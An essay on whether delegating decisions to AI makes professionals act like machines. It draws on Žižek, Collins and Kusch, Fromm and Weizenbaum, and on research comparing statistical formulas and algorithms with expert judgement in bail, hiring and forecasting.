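# Delegating judgement to AI, and whether it makes professionals act like machines

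## What Žižek said and how it applies to work

Delegating judgement to AI means letting a computer system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person still has to answer for. A doctor does this by accepting a program's reading of a scan, and a recruiter does it by interviewing only the applicants the software ranks highest. One worry is that the machine may be wrong. Another is that people who work this way for long enough might stop deciding anything and just carry out whatever the system gives them, so that automation makes people act more like machines. This second worry is called the inversion claim here because it reverses the more familiar story in which machines come to act more like people.

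The claim developed from a much narrower remark by Slavoj Žižek, a Slovenian philosopher who interprets politics and popular culture using the ideas of Hegel and the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan.

### From talking like a chatbot to being a subject

In *Artificial Idiocy*, a March 2023 essay for Project Syndicate that the Taipei Times also ran, Žižek writes that the real danger is that "communicating with chatbots might make real people talk like chatbots". Such people would miss nuance and irony, and say only exactly what they think they want to say. He plays down the risk that people will mistake a chatbot for a person.

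That would be a loss if speech works as Žižek, following the German writer Heinrich von Kleist, thinks it does. On this view, people often start talking before they have finished a thought and find out what they think as they talk, sometimes to their own surprise. Someone who only transmits settled messages has given that up. Žižek's example of such a person is Prince Myshkin, the saintly hero of Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*, who takes everything literally and, on the reading Žižek prefers, does terrible damage to the people around him without noticing. His example of the opposite is a psychoanalyst whom a friend of his once consulted. The friend supposed that analysts like to hear about hatred of fathers, so he made some up. The analyst made a show of scolding him for disrespect, and the friend understood from this that the analyst had not believed a word.

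Part of the essay is out of date. Žižek doubted that a chatbot could see the joke in a bar's mock-generous beer offer, but current models handle such jokes easily. This weakens his warning, because people who pick up the habits of a chatbot that can handle irony won't necessarily lose their own sense of irony.

By August 2025, Žižek himself had noticed a reversal in what users fear about AI. According to *WHY WE REMAIN ALIVE ALSO IN A DEAD INTERNET* (Žižek, 2025), users at first feared that they would begin to talk like ChatGPT. With the later versions, they fear that AI talks like a human being, so that they often can't tell which of the two they are dealing with. On this account, the newer fear has largely replaced the one behind the inversion claim.

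The same essay describes a scene from academic life in which an author has ChatGPT write a paper, a journal has ChatGPT review it, and a reader has ChatGPT summarise it, while the humans listen to music or meditate. The people in this scene delegate their work to machines, but they don't act like machines themselves. Žižek comes nearer to the inversion claim at the start of the essay, where he writes that algorithms already regulate daily life and impose choices that people take to be free. He asserts this more than he argues for it.

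A very similar joke, about a student's AI-written essay and a teacher's "grading AI", circulated on Twitter under Žižek's name. Beran, in *Machines, our favourite pretext*, could not tell whether it was genuine. Sayings credited to Žižek need some care, including the slogan that the danger is humans acting like machines, which paraphrases a 2023 sentence about how people talk.

In Munich on 22 May 2026, Žižek moved to a more abstract question. In *WHY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE IS NOT A SUBJECT*, he asks whether people remain subjects when they are totally immersed in AI. "Subject" is a technical term that roughly means whatever in a person never quite fits the words they use or the role they hold, not a person with a rich inner life. When someone tries to express themselves fully and fails, Žižek considers the failure itself to be the subject. A father, for instance, is never entirely equal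 to the title of father. Subjects also hear a request and wonder what the other person really wants from them. Žižek's colleague Alenka Zupančič, whom he quotes at length, doubts that ChatGPT does this with its users. Requests at work often raise this question. When the boss asks for the sales figures by Friday, a good assistant wonders what they are for.

Žižek argues that chatbot users are still subjects because they go on treating the machine as a hidden master whom they must question. In his view, the subject would disappear only in someone fully immersed in Neuralink, Elon Musk's project for linking brains directly to computers. Nothing an accountant does with a chatbot comes close to that. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this argument, which makes it a poor guide to what happens in offices.

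Žižek does mention work in the talk, when he describes a fantasy of capitalism without humans in which algorithms choose the investments, self-learning machines improve the physical work, and computers handle the advertising. He calls this a utopia, and the workers in it have disappeared rather than become mechanical. In *HARARI'S 2030s* (August 2026), Žižek discusses the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that AI is now an agent able to redefine its own tasks, and asks whether a language without subjects still functions as language. In all these texts he is concerned with speech and subjectivity, and he mentions jobs only in passing.

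### Interpassivity

Interpassivity, an older idea of Žižek's, has more to do with delegation. It means letting someone or something else enjoy or believe on one's behalf. According to Swales's (2026) encyclopedia entry *Interpassivity*, the Austrian philosopher Robert Pfaller introduced the term in 1996, when critics were praising interactive art and media. Van Oenen writes in *Interpassivity revisited* that the concept helped explain why some artworks seem to provide their own audience response.

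The standard example is canned laughter. In *The Interpassive Subject*, Žižek describes staring at a television comedy after a hard day's work. He doesn't laugh once, but he feels relieved afterwards because the recorded audience has laughed for him. Pfaller's example is a scholar who photocopies a library book and goes home as satisfied as if they had read it, despite knowing that photocopiers can't read. Pfaller explains this satisfaction as "double delegation". The scholar delegates the reading to the machine, and the belief that this counts as reading to an imagined, naive onlooker, who might see the light move down each page and think the machine was reading.

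The photocopier example has a parallel in modern offices, where someone asks an AI system to summarise a forty-page contract, files the summary, and feels that they have dealt with the contract. An auditor who later finds the word "reviewed" in the log may even play the part of the naive onlooker. But the concept only partly fits. Swales defines interpassivity as handing over enjoyment and belief, and expressly excludes labour and responsibility. A manager who leaves a hiring decision to a model hands over the labour and would often like to hand over the responsibility too. Pfaller himself warns against stretching the concept. Here it can at most explain why people feel finished when a machine has done the work, not why they gave the machine the decision in the first place.

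Žižek also argues in his essay that a person can believe through somebody else but cannot know that way, which limits what can be delegated. If the model has read the contract and the lawyer hasn't, the lawyer does not know what is in it, however much the lawyer trusts the model.

Another passage is hard to reconcile with the inversion claim. Žižek thinks that mechanical routine can be a relief. Military drill or a simple physical job leaves the mind free to roam because someone else controls the process. He also finds something puppet-like in judges and kings, whose duty is to formally approve what other people have worked out. So people acted mechanically at work long before computers, and Žižek does not always see this as a loss.

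Sublation Magazine's *ChatGPT, Interpassivity and the Decay of the Utopian* (2023) applies the idea to chatbots, with creativity in place of enjoyment. It argues that people may let AI interpret the world for them while fully aware of its limits. In another column from 2023, Gulf Times' *the post human desert*, Žižek describes a similar attitude in users who know very well that no real person is there but feel as though one is. If this is right, telling staff that a system makes mistakes will do little to keep them alert. That seems plausible, but the one case in the magazine article suggests otherwise. Its author asked ChatGPT for an essay in defence of "whataboutism", received a long account of why whataboutism is questionable, and rejected it.

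Žižek comes closest to discussing professional responsibility in an extract from another of his articles, which Belshaw copied into *Žižek on ChatGPT*, though the words may be those of a writer Žižek is quoting. In the extract, people let an AI persona speak for them and, when it says something unacceptable, protest, "That wasn't me! It was my AI." Professionals who delegate work to AI are in a similar position, except that they cannot use this excuse.

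### The terms, in one office

An insurance claims office can supply the examples for a more exact vocabulary.

*Judgement* is deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it, including what matters and when to set a rule aside. For example, a customer who spent the month in hospital files a claim two days late, and the claims handler has to decide whether the deadline should count. *Rule-following* is acting on a fixed instruction, or on a system's output, without considering whether it fits the case. A handler who did this would see the date and send the refusal. A handler who used judgement might also refuse, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the handler was following a rule.

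*Delegation* is letting an AI system make or in effect settle a decision for which a person remains responsible, as when software recommends paying or refusing an insurance claim and the letter goes out under the handler's name. *Overreliance* is the narrower case of accepting wrong AI output when the person could have found the error. For example, the software classes a claim as flood damage, which the policy excludes, and the handler signs the refusal even though photographs in the file plainly show that a storm tore a hole in the roof. A handler who accepts a correct recommendation has not over-relied, even without looking at the file. If the recommendation is wrong but nothing within reach could have revealed the error, the handler was unlucky rather than over-reliant.

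*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse. For example, a handler who used to price roof repairs from photographs leaves the pricing to software for three years, then can't do it when the system goes down. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. A trainee who joined after the software arrived has never priced a roof, so can't do it either. The handler may only need practice, but the trainee needs teaching. Beran makes the point about students, saying that AI can write their essays but can't do their learning for them.

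### Five claims in one

The inversion claim bundles together at least five claims about the world, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. People defer to AI. To test this, give people wrong advice from a machine and see how much more often they go wrong than people who had no advice.
2. People lose skills. Measure their unassisted performance, meaning how well they do the task without the AI, before and after a period of using it.
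3. People fail to gain skills. Train one group of beginners with AI and another without, then test both groups without it.
4. People copy AI's language. Look for the turns of phrase that chatbots favour in what people say and write on their own.
5. People hold jobs that consist of carrying out AI's instructions. Find out who or what sets the next task, and whether the worker may refuse it.

One of these claims can be true without the others. An engineer might accept every suggestion from a model and still be able to do the work alone. A courier whose app dictates each turn may have excellent judgement but no permission to use it, in which case the problem is the design of the job. Deferring to a system that is usually right can produce better decisions than not deferring, so deference is not a fault in itself. Žižek's 2023 warning covers only the copying of language, so evidence for it would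 neither support nor weaken the other four claims.

### How many people use AI at work

In the United States, 28% of employees say they use AI at least weekly. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports this figure from a two-year study by Jobs for the Future, The Families & Workers Fund and the polling company Gallup.

AI use looks more modest when measured by working hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a nationally representative survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed respondents used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% the previous November, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours and saved an estimated 2.2%. In a 40-hour week, 6.3% is about two and a half hours averaged over all workers, or roughly five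 and a half averaged over those who use it for work.

The small number of hours doesn't rule out that AI makes people act like machines, because hours are a poor measure of delegation. Accepting a recommendation takes seconds and may settle something that used to take an afternoon. The tracker also covers only generative AI, so it leaves out much of the older software that scores loan applications or assigns shifts.

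Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, and that most report no change in mental effort. This is weak evidence against the inversion claim, though someone who had gradually stopped checking a system's output would find it hard to notice the change. Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that users see gains in speed and creativity. It also reports that they are already more likely than other employees to hold good jobs, so a simple comparison of users with non-users will tend to overstate AI's benefits.

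## What it means to act like a machine

Nobody can tell whether people who use AI at work have started to act like machines without first defining what that means. The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch provide a usable definition in *The Shape of Actions* (1998), which divides the things people do on purpose into two kinds.

### Actions that repeat and actions that vary

A *mimeomorphic* action is one that people try, or are content, to do in the same way whenever the same situation comes up. A *polimorphic* action has to vary with the social context. Penguin Random House's description of the book (1999) gives a golf swing as an example of the first and a love letter as an example of the second. A golfer wants every swing to come out the same, but sending everybody the same love letter would defeat its purpose. According to the software tester Michael Bolton on his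 site DevelopSense, "mimeo" refers to copying, as in the mimeograph machine, and "poli" is a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city".

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, contrast a salute with a greeting. A soldier can repeat the same salute all day, but someone who greets a colleague with exactly the same words and gesture five times in one morning will seem to be joking or unwell.

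Many activities contain both kinds of action. Edgar Whitley's review of the book, *Heard the one about the polimorphic action?* (Times Higher Education, 2000), uses cycling as an example. Balancing on a bicycle is mimeomorphic because formulae can describe it, even if few cyclists could explain how they do it. Riding through traffic is polimorphic because it depends on what other road users expect.

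An action's difficulty is a poor guide to which kind it is. *Ways of Going On*, which applies the distinction to medicine, separates actions that are too physically complicated to mechanise from actions that people can master only through socialisation, by living among others who already do them. Robots may be unable to make a tricky surgical stitch for years, even though it involves no judgement about people. Breaking bad news to a family is hard because it does require that judgement.

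Collins and Kusch hold that machines cannot act but can mimic mimeomorphic actions, which people perform the same way each time. A machine can therefore take over such actions.

Suppose a bank turns down anyone with a credit score below 640. A loan officer sees a score of 631 and sends the refusal. The officer is trying to treat every 631 alike, and the bank wouldn't want the answer to depend on the officer's mood. This is a mimeomorphic action, and software can do it instead with nothing lost.

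Then the applicant rings to appeal. She says her score fell because her former husband stopped paying a joint credit card after they separated, and that she has never missed a payment of her own. The officer has to work out whether this is an explanation or an excuse, which documents would settle it, and whether the bank set the cut-off with people like her in mind. The same story might deserve a different response if the officer had already heard it that month from three other clients of the same broker. No fixed response is right for everyone who tells it, so hearing the appeal is a polimorphic action.

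Now suppose the bank gives the officer a form for appeals, with a menu that assigns points to "divorce", "illness", "error in the file" and "other". After a few months the officer listens only until a word matches the menu. Hearing an appeal has become a mimeomorphic action, and the bank could hand that over to software too. The most defensible form of the inversion claim is that work that used to vary with the case becomes repetitive because a system requires it. But the officer is still a person acting on purpose, and could put the menu aside if the bank allowed it.

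### Older warnings

The slogan about humans acting like machines, now attributed to Žižek, is closer to a line by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. In *The Sane Society* (1955), Fromm predicted that both capitalist and communist countries would fill up with well-fed people who "make machines which act like men and produce men who act like machines". As their intelligence rose and their reason deteriorated, they would get better at manipulating the world and worse at understanding it.

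Fromm blamed the way societies organise people more than he blamed technology. Large factories, centralised states and mass parties need people who fit in smoothly, and in the West these institutions produce them through conditioning, suggestion and pay. His essay *The Present Human Condition* describes the result as someone who feels free and independent yet willingly does what others expect. He wanted to keep industry but decentralise it, and to give workers a share in management. At the bank, this would mean letting loan officers help decide whether appeals need a menu at all. But Fromm was describing whole societies, so it is hard to use his account to tell whether a particular loan officer has become a robot.

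Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, was more concerned with the decisions themselves. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take in emotions and other things that don't reduce to numbers. In these terms, the bank is deciding when it applies its cut-off, and the officer who hears the appeal is choosing.

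Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes Weizenbaum's argument that there are some acts of thought that only humans ought to attempt, however intelligent machines become. His claim is about what people should do, so evidence about a machine's accuracy can neither prove nor refute it. He also thought that computers had only strengthened existing pressures. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that those pressures had driven man to "an ever more mechanistic image of himself".

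Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, sees a similar danger in the way people talk about AI today. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. AI systems have become much better at solving problems since then, but that doesn't answer Vallor's question. A bank that rates its officers only by applications cleared per hour already judges them the way it would judge software.

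Vallor also suggests that people learn to be fair or patient by practising on real cases, and that they may lose these moral skills, or never gain them, if machines handle the cases instead. An officer who hasn't heard a proper appeal for five years might no longer notice what is unfair in one. This is a prediction about people, so evidence could count against it.

### A Turing test for people

Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, ask how anyone would detect the change. In a Turing test, an observer questions hidden participants and tries to tell the humans from the machines, and a machine does well if the observer takes it for a person. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), Frischmann and Selinger reverse the test and look for people whom the observer takes for machines. They compare people with "simple machines", which they describe in *Why a Commitment to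 Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* as programmed and fully predictable. They propose four versions of the test, covering arithmetic, random numbers, common sense and rationality.

When a person is mistaken for a machine, somebody still has to evaluate what has happened. A person who did arithmetic as quickly and accurately as a computer would pass for one, and Frischmann and Selinger see nothing dehumanising in that. A test that asks for random numbers can distinguish people from computers because people who try to be random tend to avoid a number they have just used. Someone who produced numbers the way a computer does would have an unusual ability but would be no less human.

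The rationality version is closer to office life. People usually reveal that they are human by not making the choices that would best serve their goals, but they do this less often in tightly constrained surroundings. Frischmann and Selinger's example is the "I agree" button under a website's terms of use. Reading the terms would be a waste of time, so people click, and a simple machine programmed to be rational would click too. They had not formally run this experiment when the book came out, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't confirm it.

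Frischmann tells a more revealing story in *Reversing Turing*. Annoyed by the many birthday notifications he got from Facebook, he changed his listed birthday to a random date in midsummer. Greetings arrived again on that date, including two from close relatives who knew his real birthday but apparently didn't use that knowledge to see that the prompt was wrong. Two relatives don't establish a trend, but this is the kind of behaviour to look for at work.

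Nursing Clio's review of the book (2018) welcomed the reversed test as clever but had doubts about its details. One difficulty is deciding which kind of machine to compare people with. IEET's *Reverse Turing Tests* points out that the properties people call machine-like are likely to reflect their shared beliefs about machines. Frischmann and Selinger's machines are predictable and do what their programmers told them to do, but most people would not describe a chatbot that way.

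### The argument in three premises

These warnings suggest an argument, although none of the writers puts it in quite this form:

1. A tool needs cases in a form it can handle.
2. People who work with the tool learn to supply that form.
3. The habit spreads to cases that need more.

If all three are true, people who work with the tool will end up treating mechanically some cases that call for judgement.

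A credit-scoring model needs numbers in the right fields, but a loan officer can paste an applicant's whole letter into a chatbot. The argument that AI makes professionals act like machines is therefore initially weaker for language models than for older software, though a bank may well require its officers to fill in forms to use the chatbot.

Workers probably learn to supply the form, because the tool is no use to them otherwise, though this is an empirical question. Bolton saw something similar in software testing. The repeatable parts of a tester's work are easy to observe and write down, so training and discussion concentrate on them and almost ignore the less visible skill of working out how to test. This happened with ordinary scripts and documents, without language models.

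Whether the habit spreads is also an empirical question, and the argument depends on the answer. An officer might use the menu for ordinary appeals and still listen carefully to unusual ones. Routine might even help. Bolton notes that a driver who changes gear without thinking is better able to deal with merging and left turns, and a loan officer who doesn't have to think about the cut-off may likewise have more attention for the appeal. Frischmann and Selinger ask, but don't settle, whether constrained surroundings affect people only while they are in them or for longer. A bank could find out by giving the menu to a random half of its officers, taking it away after a year, and then giving all the officers appeals that fit none of the options. If the habit spreads, the officers who had the menu should miss more of what matters in those appeals.

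Even that experiment would not test part of the third premise, because "need more" is a value judgement. Two people can agree on every fact about the divorced applicant and still disagree about whether the bank should make an exception for her or treat everyone the same.

The abstract of *Mind, Language, Work* (2025), a philosophical essay on AI ideology, warns that humans may become "robots of AI-powered systems" and adds that this stage has already arrived. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the habit spreads, not just that people use the tools.

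### Professionals have always followed rules

Following rules doesn't seem to be enough to make someone act like a machine. If it were, many professionals would have been machine-like long before computers. Pilots run through checklists, accountants apply standards, and nurses count the swabs before a surgeon closes the wound, but nobody thinks this makes them robots. Following rules often benefits everyone. Patients would be worse off if nurses counted only when they chose to, and in some kinds of prediction, a fixed rule is more accurate than the experts who want to override it.

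The objection is right about rules, so the inversion claim has to be narrower. People act like machines when they carry on with a checklist after it has stopped making sense. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, observes that human rule-following often involves breaking the rule. Older AI programs followed their rules mechanically and failed tests that required understanding when breaking a rule was legitimate. A nurse will stop counting swabs if the patient's heart stops, because the nurse knows what the count is for. Workers in dispute with an employer sometimes "work to rule", doing exactly what the rulebook requires. This can bring a workplace to a halt, since ordinary work depends on people who know when to bend the rules.

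Collins and Kusch's own examples of organisations, McDonald's and military drill, don't help much with this. Whitley found them rather obvious, and repetition is largely the aim of both. A bank also wants repetition from its loan officers, but it wants them to notice exceptions too.

People don't always lose something when a tool takes over some of their thinking. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) classes technology as harmful if it displaces human cognitive labour, beneficial if it enhances that labour, and neutral if it simply replaces it. One of Guest's examples is the alarm clock, which does the job of the knocker-upper, a person who woke people for work. Relying on an alarm clock means delegating a task to a machine, but it doesn't make someone act like a machine.

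### The beer joke and the goats

Language models raise a different difficulty, because they don't follow rules in the old sense. Programmers used to question experts and write down the rules the experts seemed to follow. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of human language, which Collins considers much closer to how people pick up a culture, though still not the same. Chatbots can now write a passable love letter, the sort of thing Collins and Kusch thought machines could not mimic. Their distinction no longer predicts what machines can take over, though it still describes what people do.

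Žižek's test for chatbots in his Project Syndicate essay was a bar's offer of one beer for the price of two, with a second beer "absolutely free". The customer pays for two beers and gets two, and the joke is that the bar admits this while presenting it as a bargain. Current models handle the joke easily, but this proves less than it might seem to. Žižek explains the joke himself, and the essay has been online since March 2023, so a model could have learned the explanation along with the joke. A better test would use a situation that nobody had written about.

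In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne tried a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a contestant picks one of three boxes. One box contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the remaining boxes to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the other closed box. Switching wins the car two times out of three, because the first choice is right only one time in three. Collins and Thorne set the game among the survivors of an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch.

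All 20 models recommended switching, and several mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that it didn't change the logic. Collins and Thorne also asked people the question after explaining the original puzzle. All ten who gave usable replies considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, and one wrote that it was "about context".

The contrast is a little less stark than it looks. Collins and Thorne received fourteen replies and discarded four, two of which gave an answer with no explanation, so it is unclear whether those people had thought about the goats. The models are also a year and a half old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Collins and Thorne expected later models to solve the puzzle, but only because people would have written about it by then.

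Collins and Thorne's paper contains some evidence against that explanation. In 2023 ChatGPT gave the standard Monty Hall answer even when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got the glass-door variant right, perhaps because people had discussed it online. But ChatGPT also got a variant right that Collins had made up, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how.

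The experiment is better evidence of how those models went wrong than of what models can't do. Collins and Thorne call one kind of failure "overshadowing", in which a model can give the standard answer to a slightly changed problem because so many texts discuss the standard version. They cite a case in which GPT-4o considered a variation on Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment about a cat that may be alive or dead. The cat was already dead when it went into the box, but GPT-4o still gave it a 50% chance of being alive. An old rule-based program might have failed by applying an instruction too strictly, whereas GPT-4o failed by giving the answer that usually goes with that sort of question.

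Collins worries that language models might socialise people to be like them, rather than the other way round. A loan officer who picked up the habit of overshadowing wouldn't look much like one of Fromm's robots, because the officer's letters could be warm and fluent, with a sympathetic sentence about the divorce. The letters could still say only what such letters usually say.

### Rigid, average or unreflective

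"Like a machine" can therefore mean at least three things.

A *rigid* person responds the same way even when a relevant part of the case has changed. An example is the loan officer who refuses every applicant with a score of 631, whatever they say on the phone. Researchers can test for rigidity by changing one important fact and seeing whether the response changes, much as Collins and Thorne did with the apocalypse.

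An *average* person gives the usual response to each kind of case. To detect this, researchers have to compare the work of many people with and without AI and see whether those who use it have become more alike. One officer's letters aren't enough, because a conventional letter may be right for the case.

An *unreflective* person doesn't consider whether the response fits. This corresponds to rule-following as defined earlier, and it is the hardest of the three to observe because the response may happen to be right. Asking for reasons helps only a little, since people can make them up afterwards. A more informative test is to plant an error that the person could spot, as Frischmann accidentally did with his birthday.

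An officer who has thought hard about fairness and decided never to make exceptions is rigid but reflective. Another officer might be unreflective, signing the model's drafts without reading them, and still send out letters that vary more than the ones the officer used to write.

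## When following a model beats human judgement

A loan officer who unthinkingly follows the software's recommendations may still make better decisions than a colleague who thinks hard about every file. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas for seventy years, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. If that holds for modern office work, many people should defer to machines more than they do now.

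### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist and therapist, started the argument in 1954 with a short book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. An expert who predicts "clinically" forms an overall view from the person's test scores, interview notes and history. Predicting "statistically" means putting facts into a formula derived from past cases and accepting the result. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, on questions such as which students would get good grades and which parolees would reoffend, and the experts were clearly more accurate in almost none of them.

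In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared formulas with expert judgement across 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper. More experienced experts fared no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

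These formulas were crude, and they left out things the experts often knew. The experts still did worse, partly because they were inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from a personality test, and built a formula for each one that imitated that clinician's diagnoses. The formula was usually a little more accurate than the clinician, because it weighted the test answers as the clinician did but applied those weights the same way every time. These clinicians would have made better diagnoses if they had been as consistent as machines.

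In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of inconsistency "noise", meaning unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. They describe an insurance company that had several of its underwriters price the same made-up cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file. Among the company's claims adjusters, the median difference was 43%.

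A little arithmetic explains how a flawed formula can beat people who are right on average. A common measure of error squares each mistake and takes the mean, and it splits neatly into two parts:

*mean squared error = bias² + noise²*

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose a formula values every claim 10% too low. Its bias is 10 and its noise is zero, so its mean squared error (bias squared plus noise squared) is 100. A team of adjusters whose valuations are correct on average but vary with a standard deviation of 20% has a mean squared error of 400, four times the formula's, even though the formula is wrong on every claim.

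Rigidity is still a fault. A noisy office has the opposite fault, giving different answers when nothing relevant has changed. A good formula avoids both if its inputs include the relevant facts.

### Judges and bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make this prediction from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, using several hundred thousand cases in New York City. The algorithm mainly predicted whether a defendant would fail to return to court, because that was the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

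Comparing the algorithm with the judges was hard because the data show outcomes, such as missed court dates, only for defendants whom a judge released. The judges may have jailed some people for good reasons that weren't in the file, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. The algorithm would then wrongly treat those people as no riskier than released defendants with the same record.

The study avoids this problem by comparing judges who see much the same mix of defendants but differ in leniency. It starts with everyone whom the lenient judges released. The algorithm then picks the riskiest of them to jail, one after another, until the jailing rate matches that of a stricter judge. Because the outcomes of all these people are on record, the study can compare the algorithm with the stricter judge without guessing what people who were never free would have done.

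In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the algorithm's ranking cut crime (here mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The researchers also built an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, to find out where the judges went wrong. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as signal.

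These gains are large, but they come from a simulation in which the algorithm's decisions are always followed, and they don't carry over to every algorithm that courts use. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. A court that follows it gets consistency, but *Psychological AI* points out that its predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

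### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms where managers could see a prediction about each applicant and overrule it. The firms were hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and what they would do in various situations at work. An algorithm used the answers to rate about 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to take the test into account but let them hire whomever they preferred.

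The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. This mattered because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. Among workers whose jobs had ended, greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows stayed 18 days longer than reds. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with locations that didn't yet. An earlier draft of *Discretion in Hiring*, which covers 131 locations, estimates that the test increased tenure by about 15%.

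After the test arrived, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red one over a yellow or green. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who quit sooner, even when the applicant pools had similar scores. The researchers reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

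The researchers found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter tenure from hires in return for faster work, though they had data on output per hour for only about a quarter of the hires.

The data don't include job offers, so a manager who offered the job to three greens, got three refusals and then hired a yellow would look like someone who overruled the test. The managers also chose how often to make exceptions, so this was not an experiment. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary from the economics institute that circulated the paper, reports that relying on the scores does better than allowing managers to use discretion. That slightly overstates the finding, since the firms left the final choice with the managers throughout. Hoffman and colleagues do establish fairly well that managers often overrule the test out of bias or error, and not only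 because they have good private information, though some of the exceptions may still have been excellent.

### When an override helps

When an expert and a model disagree on a yes/no decision, exactly one of them is right. So overriding the model raises accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the disagreements.

Take 100 cases in which the model is right 90 times. The expert disagrees with it in 20 cases and is right in 30% of those, which makes 6. In the other 14 the model was right and the expert changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Accuracy falls to 90 + 6 − 14 = 82%. In general, if the model's accuracy is *a*, the expert overrides it in a share *d* of cases, and the expert is right in a share *q* of those, then

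*accuracy with overrides = a + d(2q − 1)*

The expert in the example caught 6 of the model's 10 errors, which probably feels like an excellent reason to keep an expert involved. But the expert also changed 14 correct answers to wrong ones, and those mistakes are much less memorable.

An expert who overrides the model at every disagreement makes the same decisions as they would alone, so their accuracy is still 82%. If the expert instead overrides only in the 5 cases where the evidence seems overwhelming, and is right in 4 of them, accuracy rises to 93%.

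Experts need better reasons to override a model as it improves. If the model is right in 99 cases out of 100, an expert who disagrees with it in 20 of them can be right in at most one. Overriding a new model as often as an older, less accurate one can therefore do real damage, even if the expert's skill hasn't changed.

Accuracy isn't always the right measure, though. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, a doctor should order the scan against the model's advice whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds 10%. This policy is good even though most of the scans ordered this way will turn out to be unnecessary.

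To apply these findings, an organisation has to know how often its experts are right when they disagree with the model, but few can know this. If a loan officer approves someone the model would have refused, the bank eventually sees whether the loan is repaid. But if the officer refuses someone the model would have approved, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid, which is the same problem as with bail. The bank could find out by following the model in a random sample of disagreements. An officer who has seen the results, and follows the model in ordinary cases because of them, is still using judgement to decide when to rely on the model.

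### Rejecting good advice

As well as accepting wrong answers from machines, people reject right ones. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this rejection "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Seeing the model make mistakes put them off, and they forgave similar mistakes in humans more easily. In later work, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

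Professionals discount good advice too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI compares with human experts, cites work by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave too little weight to correct AI predictions.

Aversion to a model is a mistake only if the model is better. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* examines a forecasting task in which people and the model did about equally well, so overconfidence in the algorithm could make results worse. The people best able to detect when the model would help were mostly those who were already good at forecasting. Telling good advice from bad seems to take much of the same knowledge as making the judgement unaided, which is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will make expertise unnecessary.

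### People and AI together

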